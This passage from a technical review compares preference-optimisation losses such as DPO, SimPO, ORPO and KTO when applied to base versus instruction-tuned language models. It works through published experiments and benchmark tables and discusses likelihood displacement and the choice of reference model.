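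The base model reverses the order only if the margin exceeds 0.1 × 20 = 2, which corresponds to a loss below 0.13. The instruct model had the right order before training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that, in general, the loss at which a pair comes into the right order depends on the reference model's log-ratio for that pair. Correcting even a mild error in the reference model can require a very low loss.

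More training does not necessarily solve this, because the ideal model from step 1 can have the same fault. Its log-odds for the chosen answer are those of the reference plus the reward gap divided by β. For the base model in the example, that is −20 + 10 × gap, which is positive only if the gap exceeds 2, meaning that more than 88 per cent of people prefer the chosen answer. If 75 per cent prefer it, the ideal DPO solution still makes the rejected answer more probable. The KL penalty is keeping the model near the reference, as intended, but that only makes sense if the reference is worth staying near. Lowering β to 0.01 would bring the threshold down to 55 per cent, but would remove most of the protection the penalty provides.

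Wrong orderings are common, and not only with raw base models. Meng and colleagues tested models that had all been through SFT or full instruction tuning, and found that after DPO the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. DPO still raised the models' win rates considerably. In use, a model writes new answers rather than choosing between two existing ones, so how it orders training pairs is an imperfect guide to the quality of its answers.

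Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to fine-tuned models rather than directly to base models. In their standard procedure, the SFT model writes both answers and also serves as the reference. When they had only a dataset of 170,000 conversations whose answers came from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen answers, then used the result as both the starting model and the reference. In the example, this step would raise the chosen answer's log-probability from −60 before DPO starts measuring changes relative to the reference. Because both answers are written as replies, it would probably raise the rejected answer's log-probability too, but by less.

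*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that practitioners typically reserve DPO for models that are already aligned and for clean data. The main reason it gives is that DPO has no separate reward model to smooth over mislabelled pairs, so DPO can overfit to them.

The reference can also differ from the model that training starts with. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes the reference as adjusting each pair's weight. It runs preference optimisation once, then uses the trained model as the reference for a second run. If the second run starts from the original model, the initial weights are no longer all 0.5. By the gradient above, a pair's initial weight is σ of β times the first run's improvement in its log-odds, so pairs that the model learned get more weight. This makes better use of the data, but it does not correct the order of a pair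 that the first run could not learn.

### When the chosen answer becomes less probable

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so it can fall while both answers become less probable. The base model in the example would also reach a loss of 0.44 if the chosen answer's log-probability fell from −60 to −64 and the rejected answer's from −40 to −50. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the average log-probability of chosen answers likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the paper calls the displacement benign if these are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

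Razin and colleagues produced the effect by running DPO on a single preference pair with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each model had first been given a pass of SFT on the preferred replies. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs. Most of that drop was harmless, because variants such as "yes" became more likely instead. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

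The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. Each token's score is the inner product of its vector with the model's internal state. Training on a pair moves the internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors, which also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in a similar direction. When the two answers are similar, what they have in common largely cancels out of this difference. If "No" is chosen over "Never", and "Never" is just a stronger negation, the difference points away from negation and towards "Yes".

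For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden vectors that the model computes at each position. Let H_w be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and H_l the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The score was tested by training three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the effect.

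Displacement also occurred in base models without SFT, so skipping SFT does not prevent it. The starting model still matters because the CHES score is computed from that model's hidden vectors. A preference pair that is harmless for one model may therefore cause displacement in another, though Razin and colleagues do not test this by comparing base and instruct versions.

The starting model matters even more when it writes the training pairs. Razin and colleagues had two instruct models each answer a set of unsafe requests twice, and marked refusals as better than compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of the requests both answers were refusals, and a small ranking model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent, although refusing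 was the only goal of the training.

Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers also prevented it, but filtering raised refusals more. Pairs written by a variety of other models and labelled by humans did not cause displacement either. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following, where DPO usually improves results.

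### Who writes the answers in the pairs

On-policy pairs, as in Meng and colleagues' Instruct setup, contain the model's own answers, while off-policy pairs contain answers from other sources. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) collects and ranks on-policy pairs in rounds, each time using the updated model both to generate answers and as the reference model. Collecting judgements throughout training takes a lot of resources. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding option, which is to generate one batch of on-policy pairs before training and mix it with existing off-policy data.

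The case for on-policy data follows from the worked example. The model would almost never write an answer with a log-probability of −60, and raising that to −58 changes little in practice. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer that the model would not have written also achieves little, and the lost probability may move to any other answer. On-policy pairs change the probabilities of answers the model does write. *3D-Properties* (2024) compared combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers in mathematics and found DPO most stable and most accurate when both the chosen and rejected answers were on-policy. Its off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and its off-policy rejected answers came from an older model, Qwen1.5-7B.

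If a weak model is trained only on its own answers, it has only weak answers to learn from. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared on-policy pairs, made from a model's own best and worst answers as scored by a reward model, with off-policy pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The off-policy pairs produced a clearly higher length-controlled win rate for a Mistral model from the "Base" setup, but the on-policy pairs did better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it.

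*InCo-DPO* provides some of the most direct evidence that the best training data depend on the starting model. It suggests that the higher quality of Qwen's answers outweighed their mismatch with Mistral's own. The two instruct models presumably had less to gain from better answers, so the mismatch mattered more for them. Three models from three families are too few to show when quality outweighs mismatch, and the off-policy answers came from an unusually strong model.

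*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) attributes the disagreement to the task instead. It uses DPO throughout, varies only the source of the preference pairs, and reports that on-policy data help mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and make little difference in open-ended tasks such as creative writing. This fits the *3D-Properties* result but does not explain the reversal between Mistral and the two instruct models, because *InCo-DPO* measured all three on the same general test. Both the task and the starting model probably matter.

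Razin and colleagues' experiment adds a reason for caution with strong instruct models, whose two samples may be nearly the same. Taking the best and worst of five samples, as Meng and colleagues did, should make the pairs more distinct. If neither sample from a raw base model answers the request, training it to prefer the better one teaches it little about answering. Pairs written by a stronger model start with very low probabilities assigned to them by the base model. In either case, some SFT first makes the pairs more useful.

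### Losses that drop the reference, the pairs or the SFT stage

Other methods remove one or more of DPO's requirements. In the table below, r is ln(π_θ / π_ref) for an answer, a is the answer's average log-probability per token, and o is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p = eᵃ. The subscripts w and l mark the chosen and rejected answers.

| Method | Loss | Reference model | Data | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
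| DPO | −ln σ(β(r_w − r_l)) | Yes | Pairs | Normally first |
| IPO | (r_w − r_l − 1/(2τ))² | Yes | Pairs | Normally first |
| KTO | Good answer: λ_D(1 − σ(β(r − z₀))); bad answer: λ_U σ(β(r − z₀)) | Yes | Single answers labelled good or bad | Normally first |
| SimPO | −ln σ(β(a_w − a_l) − γ) | No | Pairs | Normally first |
| CPO | −ln σ(β(ln π_w − ln π_l)) − λ ln π_w | No | Pairs | Term in the loss |
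| ORPO | −a_w − λ ln σ(o_w − o_l) | No | Pairs | Term in the loss |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so DPO can overfit when every label is certain. To address this, IPO (identity preference optimisation) gives the margin a fixed target, but that target is still relative to the reference model. The base model in the example would have to gain more than 20 in log-odds to reverse the order, so hitting the target exactly would reverse it only if τ were below 0.025. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) removes the reference but uses total log-probabilities, which tend to be lower for longer answers.

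KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, does without pairs. Each answer needs only a label, good or bad, and the weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate when one kind is much rarer. The value z₀ estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall, and a good answer lowers the loss by gaining more than that. (Meng and colleagues print the term for bad answers with the sign inside σ reversed, which would reward the model for writing them. The version in the table follows *SLIME*.)

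KTO makes data easier to collect when starting from a base model, because people can write the good answers and the model can generate the bad ones. But its loss still measures each answer relative to the reference model, so raising a good answer's log-probability from −60 to −58 counts exactly as much as raising another's from −38 to −36. The loss has no separate term that trains the model to answer.

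SimPO removes the reference model and compares the two answers by their average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not decide the result. The chosen answer must also score at least γ higher than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5 and a γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

Unlike DPO, SimPO distinguishes the two models in the worked example. If both answers are 20 tokens long, β is 2 and γ is 1, the expression inside σ after training is 2 × (−2.9 + 2.2) − 1 = −2.4 for the base model and 2 × (−1.8 + 2.2) − 1 = −0.2 for the instruct model. The losses are 2.49 and 0.80, and the weights on the next update are 0.92 and 0.55, whereas DPO would give both models a weight of 0.35.

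SimPO keeps pushing hard on a pair that a base model ranks in the wrong order, but it has neither an SFT term to teach the format of an answer nor a reference model to limit the damage from a strong push. *Pre-DPO* warns that dropping the reference raises the risk of forgetting. Meng and colleagues found that their models stayed close to the starting point even without one, which they credit to a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. All of those models had been through SFT, so the finding may not extend to a base model.

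Of the methods in the table, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) has the design best suited to a raw base model. Its first term, −a_w, is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens, and it teaches the model to reply and then stop. The second term compares the odds of the two answers. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* that the SFT term also replaces the reference model as a restraint, because it keeps probability on answers in the dataset, whereas DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody has checked.

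ORPO's design does not guarantee good results, and in Meng and colleagues' tests it still did better when started from an SFT checkpoint. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, report that ORPO shares several weaknesses of SFT, including poor safety on unfamiliar requests. They started all four preference methods from the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, which is a fair way to compare losses but doesn't test whether ORPO can replace the SFT stage.

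### Protecting the chosen answer

Recent losses are designed to keep chosen answers probable while still separating them from rejected ones. *SLIME*, published in February 2026, proposes a loss with three terms and no reference model. The first is an SFT term, −λ_w ln π(y_w), which decreases as the chosen answer becomes more probable, regardless of the rejected answer's probability.

The next term puts a soft floor under the tokens of the rejected answer, since a bad answer still contains plenty of good grammar and often some correct reasoning. For each token with probability p, the penalty is proportional to

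[ln(1 + exp(−ln p − δ))]^2.5, with δ = 1.25

This is about 0.14 for a token with probability 0.5 and about 21 for one with probability 0.01. It pushes the probability of very unlikely tokens back up, against the direction of the preference term.

That preference term is max(0, 1.5 − Δ) · σ(−2.5(Δ − 1)), where Δ is the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The term drops to zero once the gap reaches 1.5, so it stops pushing the model to suppress the rejected answer. The paper defines Δ inconsistently, using total log-probabilities in the main text and per-token averages in the appendix. A gap of 1.5 is small for totals but very large for per-token averages, so anyone reproducing the method has to find out which the code uses.

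*SLIME* provides only indirect evidence that its design prevents displacement, because it reports benchmark scores rather than the probabilities of chosen answers. On Gemma3-4B, removing the SFT term lowered scores more than removing any other part. SimPO scored below the SFT checkpoint on several tests, which *SLIME* attributes to displacement. But it set SimPO's γ to 0.2, below the range that Meng and colleagues recommend, so poor tuning could also explain the result. All the preference runs followed an SFT stage, so they don't show how the loss affects a raw base model.

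Alfano and colleagues change the balance over time instead. Their loss starts as SFT and gradually becomes preference optimisation:

(1 − α(t)) · SFT term + α(t) · preference term

The weight α(t) rises as training proceeds. The idea came from an automatic search for better losses in simulated robot tasks, where the true reward is known. With the losses that worked best, training on a pair continued well after the chosen behaviour had become more probable than the rejected one. The scheduled version reportedly also outperformed existing methods when used on a language model.

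A schedule like this makes sense for a raw base model, because the model would learn to answer before it had to distinguish good answers from bad ones. An instruct model can already answer, so the early phase would mostly train it to imitate the dataset's chosen answers, which may be worse than its own. Neither kind of SFT term fixes the problem of pairs whose answers are too similar, and Razin and colleagues' filtering still has better direct evidence there.

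### What changes inside the model

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared the internal effects of DPO, SimPO, ORPO, KTO and two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They trained LoRA weights on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using versions of UltraFeedback. The models they call "base" are the public instruct checkpoints, so the study concerns further training of instruct models.

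The first test used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's internal state at the last token. KTO and GRPO made the two kinds of answer easier to separate, while PPO and SimPO left the separation roughly unchanged. DPO and ORPO made them harder to separate in Llama-3.2 and Qwen3.

To see why, Sinha and colleagues used crosscoders, small networks that describe the states of two models with one shared set of features. Most features survived under every method. DPO tended to change the direction of shared features, while ORPO weakened them. They suggest that training directly on the difference between paired answers disrupts the model's existing representation of which answers are better, and that methods which improve the model step by step do not. They count SimPO among the step-by-step methods, but it trains on fixed pairs as DPO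 does, so the explanation does not fit their results very well.

The internal changes also don't correspond consistently to better or worse answers. On MT-Bench, where an LLM judge scores answers to conversational questions out of 10, DPO barely changed the scores of Llama-3.2 and Qwen3. ORPO cut Llama's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen's from 7.35 to 5.41, but hardly affected SmolLM3. ORPO doesn't always harm instruct models, since it improved Mistral-7B-Instruct in a run by Meng and colleagues, who used answers sampled from that model. Sinha and colleagues used UltraFeedback's existing answers, so ORPO's SFT term trained their models to imitate text that other models had written. The data may therefore explain the damage better than the loss does, though the training settings also differed.

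## Experiments that apply the same methods to both kinds of model

DPO mostly moves probability between answers that a model might already write, so it should help an instruct model more than a base model. SFT teaches a model to reply at all, so it should help a base model more. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), by a team from IBM and the Quebec research institute Mila, reports more than 300 experiments relevant to these predictions.

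### SFT and DPO on four models from 2023

The team used two pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, each matching a base model that had only been pretrained with an instruction-tuned version of it: LLaMA-1 with Vicuna-v1.3, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The preference pairs came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. HH-RLHF already has a helpful and a harmless part, and the team divided BeaverTails in a similar way. Each run trained only adapters, using either LoRA or QLoRA, for 700 steps of 16 examples. QLoRA saves memory by storing the main weights at lower precision.

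The table gives each model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after QLoRA training on helpful data.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF, SFT | HH-RLHF, DPO | BeaverTails, SFT | BeaverTails, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 2.4 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 2.5 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna-v1.3 (instruct) | 3.7 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 11.9 |

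The Mila team concludes that base models align better with SFT and instruct models with DPO. DPO beat SFT in all twelve comparisons on instruct models, including those that used the harmless data or LoRA.

The finding that SFT beats DPO on base models holds on BeaverTails but not on HH-RLHF, where DPO came out ahead for both base models on the helpful data. DPO's lead there is small for Mistral (25 wins to 19) and larger for LLaMA-1 (18 to 3). Between HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, Mistral's DPO score barely changes, from 3.1 to 3.6, while its SFT score rises from 2.4 to 7.1. SFT trains a model to imitate the chosen answers, and those in BeaverTails are fuller. Whether SFT beats DPO on a base model therefore seems to depend largely on the quality of the chosen answers.

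SFT also nearly erased the difference between the two Mistral models. After SFT on the same helpful data, they finished within about a point of each other on both datasets, whereas after DPO they were 5.8 and 11.7 points apart. For LLaMA-1 and Vicuna, the gap after SFT was about half the gap after DPO. We would expect this if SFT replaces a model's way of answering and DPO only adjusts it. The published tables don't include AlpacaEval scores from before training, so they aren't direct evidence that SFT made the instruct models worse. But one instruct model won 2.5 per cent of comparisons after one SFT run and 8.1 per cent after another, so it clearly picked up a good deal from its training data.

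Scores from before training are available for tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 53.5 to 51.9 per cent after SFT on helpful BeaverTails data and stayed at 53.5 after DPO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 38.5 to 37.1 after SFT and to 38.2 after DPO. These losses are small. The base model, by contrast, lost almost nothing on MMLU after SFT and gained 2.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

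### Why DPO did little for the base models

The Mila team suggests that DPO uses the model as its own reward model, and that a base model makes a poor one. This is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss, because the implicit reward starts at zero for every pair, whatever the starting model. The claim could still be true in a looser sense if an instruct model learns to separate good answers from bad ones more easily, but these experiments do not measure that.

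The team's main evidence is a sharp drop in Mistral-7B's score on a toxicity test, where a classifier gives higher scores to less toxic text. The model scored 1.3 before training and −9.4 after DPO on helpful BeaverTails data. But LLaMA-1, the weaker base model, scored 2.1 after the same training, and Mistral-7B scored 3.2 after DPO on helpful HH-RLHF data. If poor reward modelling were the cause, LLaMA-1's score should have dropped at least as much.

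A simpler explanation is that DPO never taught the base models to reply. After DPO on helpful BeaverTails data, Mistral-7B scored 59.4 on MMLU and 41.8 on BIG-Bench Hard, slightly above its scores before training and after SFT. It had kept the knowledge those tests measure, but it won only half as many AlpacaEval comparisons as the SFT version. Training can lower the DPO loss by making rejected answers less probable, even if the model doesn't learn to write good ones.

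Base models were also easier to damage. DPO on the harmless answers in HH-RLHF, many of which are refusals, cut Mistral-7B's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 39.5 to 14.9 per cent. The same training lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score only from 38.5 to 37.8 per cent.

SFT and DPO were run with different training settings, which complicates the comparison between them. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO. The SFT adapters had rank 64 and covered two of the weight matrices in each layer, while the DPO adapters had rank 16 and covered seven. LoRA also multiplies its update by a constant, alpha divided by rank, which was 0.25 for SFT and 2 for DPO. The learning rates alone therefore don't show which method changed the models more.

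These differences cannot easily explain the reversal on BeaverTails, because each method used the same settings for base and instruct models, but they could explain part of the reversal's size. A raw base model may need longer DPO training or a different learning rate, and 11,200 examples is a short run. The team sensibly recommends SFT followed by DPO, although its own evidence for this order comes from instruct models that other developers had trained.

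### Skipping the SFT stage

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested that advice more directly and trained all the weights instead of adapters. They applied DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO to three versions of Mistral-7B: the raw base model, the base model after SFT on UltraChat, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They used preference pairs from UltraFeedback for all three, whereas Meng and colleagues changed the data along with the starting model.

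Without the SFT stage, DPO and IPO scored lower on MT-Bench than SFT alone, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. CPO probably did so because its loss includes an SFT term. KTO has no such term, but its loss on a good answer falls only when that answer becomes more probable. That would explain why KTO worked better than DPO on a model not yet trained to respond to instructions, though the experiment does not isolate this cause.

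Tests with short or multiple-choice answers gave nearly the opposite result. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school math test, and scores on TruthfulQA.

| Method | GSM8K: SFT first | GSM8K: raw base | GSM8K: instruct | TruthfulQA: SFT first | TruthfulQA: raw base | TruthfulQA: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 | – | 37.7 | 43.7 | – | 49.5 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 68.2 |
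| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 38.1 | 41.4 | 52.3 | 67.0 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 53.0 | 67.0 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 63.9 |

Apart from IPO on GSM8K, every method scored higher when it started from the raw base model than when SFT came first. The same was true on MMLU, where scores were between 62.3 and 63.1 for methods that started from the raw base model and between 59.1 and 59.9 for those that started after SFT.

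These results don't show that SFT is unnecessary, because the tests hide the main weakness of a base model. The GSM8K test put five worked examples before each question, which supplied the format much as a URIAL prompt does. TruthfulQA and MMLU were multiple-choice, so the model never had to write a reply and stop. The results also don't include scores for raw Mistral-7B, so they can't show whether preference training improved anything. The UltraChat SFT may have lowered these scores, while the models that skipped it stayed at the base model's level.

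A similar problem affects the paper's main claim about instruct models, that starting from one greatly improves truthfulness. Saeidi and colleagues base this on KTO and IPO beating SFT by 17.5 points on TruthfulQA. But their SFT baseline is Mistral-7B-Instruct after further SFT on UltraChat. It scored 49.5, while Meng and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same instruct model without further training. The two groups may have run the test slightly differently, but preference training probably left the instruct model's truthfulness roughly unchanged, while the further SFT lowered it by about 17 points.

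The loss from further SFT does not show up on MT-Bench, so a developer who checked only the quality of conversation would miss it. The SFT version scored 7.47, against 7.51 for DPO and KTO, 7.60 for IPO and 7.08 for CPO. (The text names KTO as the best method on this test, but IPO scored highest.)

### DPO on small base models

In the first version of their paper, Ponce and Etchegoyhen applied DPO directly to two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and EuroLLM 1.7B, using about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the EuroLLM instruct model in the same way, so this is one of the few comparisons in which a base model and its instruct version learned from identical pairs. The table adds the DPO results to the English scores given earlier, on the same 1-to-5 scale.

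| Model | Base, bare request | With DPO | Base with URIAL | With DPO | Instruct | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.88 | 4.20 | – |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.14 | 2.96 | 3.12 | 3.28 | 3.46 |

When the prompt contained only the request, DPO raised each base model's score by about half a point. The URIAL prompt raised the scores more without any training, and the Llama model trained with DPO still scored 1.7 points below its instruct version.

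With URIAL, DPO added 0.18 for base Llama and 0.16 for base EuroLLM, compared with 0.18 for the EuroLLM instruct model. So once the prompt supplied the format, the EuroLLM base model gained about as much from the preference pairs as the instruct model did. The larger gain without URIAL probably comes from DPO also teaching some of the format, though inefficiently. The comparison uses only one model family and one LLM judge, but it is cleaner than most.

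DPO did not reliably teach the models to end their answers. On bare requests, endless repetition rose from 0.3 to 1.9 per cent of answers for Llama and from 3.9 to 7.8 per cent for EuroLLM. Stray computer code fell from 19.0 to 8.9 per cent for Llama but only from 23.5 to 21.6 per cent for EuroLLM. With URIAL, repetition became rarer for both models. DPO also cut the safety score of Llama with URIAL from 3.51 to 1.89, so a higher average for helpfulness and clarity did not mean a better model in every respect.

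### The Base and Instruct results in SimPO

Meng and colleagues ran the most widely reused comparison. They used Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to compare light instruction tuning with the developers' own post-training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After SimPO | Odds after DPO | Odds after SimPO |
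|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with UltraChat SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 (+6.7) | 21.5 (+13.1) | × 1.9 | × 3.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 (+9.7) | 32.1 (+15.0) | × 1.8 | × 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B with UltraChat SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 (+12.0) | 22.0 (+15.8) | × 3.4 | × 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 (+14.3) | 44.7 (+18.7) | × 1.9 | × 2.3 |

The instruct models finish well ahead and also gain more percentage points. But the same gain in points is a larger relative improvement for a model that starts lower. A 12-point gain triples a model's wins if it starts at 6 per cent, but increases them by less than half if it starts at 26 per cent.

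The last two columns allow for this by comparing odds, defined as w/(1 − w) for a win rate w. Llama-3-8B with UltraChat SFT started with odds of 0.062/0.938 = 0.066 and reached 0.182/0.818 = 0.222 after DPO, a 3.4-fold increase. Odds are a natural measure here because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the reward gap between two answers. By this measure, the Base models improved more in all four comparisons, though only slightly more for Mistral with DPO.

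On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 technical requests, the Base models gained more than the instruct models, even in percentage points. DPO raised the Base models' win rates by 9.1 points for Mistral and 12.6 for Llama, compared with 3.7 and 10.3 for the instruct models. With SimPO, the gains were 15.3 and 20.1 points for the Base models and 8.4 and 11.5 for the instruct models. Whether an instruct model "benefits more" from preference optimisation thus depends on the test and on how gains are measured, though the same kind of model ends up ahead regardless.

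Part of the Base models' gain seems to come from completing their instruction tuning. After DPO, the average AlpacaEval answer was 62 per cent longer for the Base version of Mistral and 46 per cent longer for the Base version of Llama, while the length of the instruct models' answers changed by less than 10 per cent. The length-controlled score is meant to discount length, but a model that is still learning to write a full answer can improve in other ways that an instruct model no longer can.

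One of the printed examples shows what the remaining gap can look like. When asked what language people in Argentina speak, the Base version of Llama trained with SimPO answered in one sentence that they speak Spanish, in a variety similar to those of neighbouring countries. The Instruct version named the dialect and added a numbered list on pronouns, slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues treat the longer answer as clearly better, and an LLM judge probably would too, but someone who only wanted the name of the language might not.

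### Two changes at once

The Instruct models also learned from on-policy pairs, while the Base models learned from UltraFeedback's existing answers, so any difference in gains could come from the data. A later experiment by Meng and colleagues gives some idea of how much the pairs matter. They kept Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model and changed only the model that ranked its sampled answers, from a small one to a stronger one. The DPO result rose from 40.3 to 48.2 and the SimPO result from 44.7 to 53.7, though SimPO's settings also changed.

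Better ranking alone therefore raised DPO's score by 7.9 points. In the table, the instruct models gained only 1.9 to 3.0 points more than the base models. Differences in the preference pairs could easily produce an effect that small, so the results are not good evidence that instruct models learn more from preference optimisation. The difference in final scores is much larger, about 10 to 23 points, but most of it existed before the training.

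The best settings also depended on the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β, which loosens DPO's tie to the reference model, could improve the win rate in the Mistral Base setup. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference has little benefit. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they report that a large β, such as 10, sometimes worked better. Reusing a β tuned on an instruct model would therefore understate how well a base model can perform.

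A model that starts out strong can also lose more of its ability during alignment. The next table shows GSM8K accuracy in the same four setups, with ORPO as an example of a loss that includes SFT.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B with UltraChat SFT | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-8B with UltraChat SFT | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
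| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 64.6 |

DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mathematics score by 18.9 points and raised its AlpacaEval win rate by 14.3 points. ORPO raised mathematics scores in both Base setups and lowered them in both Instruct setups, which fits the general pattern that imitating new answers helps a lightly trained model and harms a thoroughly trained one. Adding an SFT term to SimPO for Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its GSM8K score from 55.7 to 64.1 but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 53.7 to 41.4.

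These mathematics scores should be read with some caution. Meng and colleagues note that mismatched chat templates in the test may have contributed to the drops. Saeidi and colleagues also started from Mistral-7B with UltraChat SFT and ran DPO on UltraFeedback, but their GSM8K score rose from 26.8 to 30.6, while that of Meng and colleagues fell from 28.1 to 21.8. One known difference is that Saeidi and colleagues used a batch size of 8 rather than 128, so they updated the model sixteen times as often in each pass over the data. If settings like this can determine whether a score rises or falls, a single run is weak evidence of what a starting model can do.

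### Later studies and newer models

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reuses the SimPO design to test a new loss, RMiPO, on the same two models in the same Base and Instruct setups. RMiPO resembles SimPO but sets the required margin γ separately for each pair. The margin shrinks when the request raises the predictability of the chosen answer much more than that of the rejected one, so that training focuses less on pairs that are already easy.

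RMiPO reached length-controlled win rates of 22.3 per cent for Mistral and 25.2 per cent for Llama in the Base setup, and 38.1 and 49.1 per cent in the Instruct setup. These are 0.8 and 3.2 points higher than SimPO's in the Base setup, and 6.0 and 4.4 points higher in the Instruct setup. Better loss functions have evidently not closed the gap between the Base and Instruct models. The Base models may have reached the limit of what a single pass of UltraChat SFT and a fixed set of preference pairs can achieve.

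The paper does not independently replicate the SimPO results. Its scores for the starting models, DPO and SimPO match those in the SimPO paper by Meng and colleagues to the last decimal. Two of its other Llama scores, for SLiC and CPO, match that paper's main results but not its appendix, which assigns them differently. New training runs would be very unlikely to produce these matches. The two papers therefore provide only one set of evidence for the gap between Base and Instruct models.

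Liao and colleagues tested different values of β for DPO in the Mistral Base setup. Only β = 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench. Every other value did much worse, and some left the model below its starting score. This agrees with the SimPO finding.

Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2023 and 2024, and work on newer models mostly starts from either base or instruct models, not both. Sinha and colleagues used only instruct checkpoints, and the *SLIME* experiments used only pretrained ones. Comparing the two studies would be risky because they have no training method or test in common. Newer base models are less raw, so they may need less SFT than Mistral-7B did before DPO becomes useful. That would narrow the gap between base and instruct models, but these studies do not test it.

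### Leaving the base models out

In both the Mila and SimPO experiments, the instruct model beat its base counterpart on AlpacaEval after every matching run, whichever method the team used. An experimenter with limited computing time can therefore reasonably test only instruct models when choosing a model to release as an English chat assistant.

A final score is a poor measure of what a training method does, because it combines what the starting model could already do with what the training added, and the first part is usually larger. On BeaverTails, DPO beats SFT when training starts from an instruct model, but SFT beats DPO when it starts from a base model. An experiment on only one kind of model would have missed that the ranking depends on the starting model.

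The instruct models' higher scores are also limited to certain tests. In the experiments by Saeidi and colleagues, KTO reached 42.2 per cent on GSM8K from the base model and 38.3 from the instruct model, and DPO also did better from the base model. In the Mila team's tests, Mistral-7B beat Mistral-7B-Instruct on MMLU before any further training, by 59.0 to 53.5. With Llama-3, the instruct model scores much higher than the base model on GSM8K. A plausible reason is that Meta's post-training taught a good deal of mathematics and Mistral's did not, though neither company disclosed enough to check. An instruct model's advantage therefore depends partly on how well its developer did the post-training, and in which subjects and languages.

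### What holds for English

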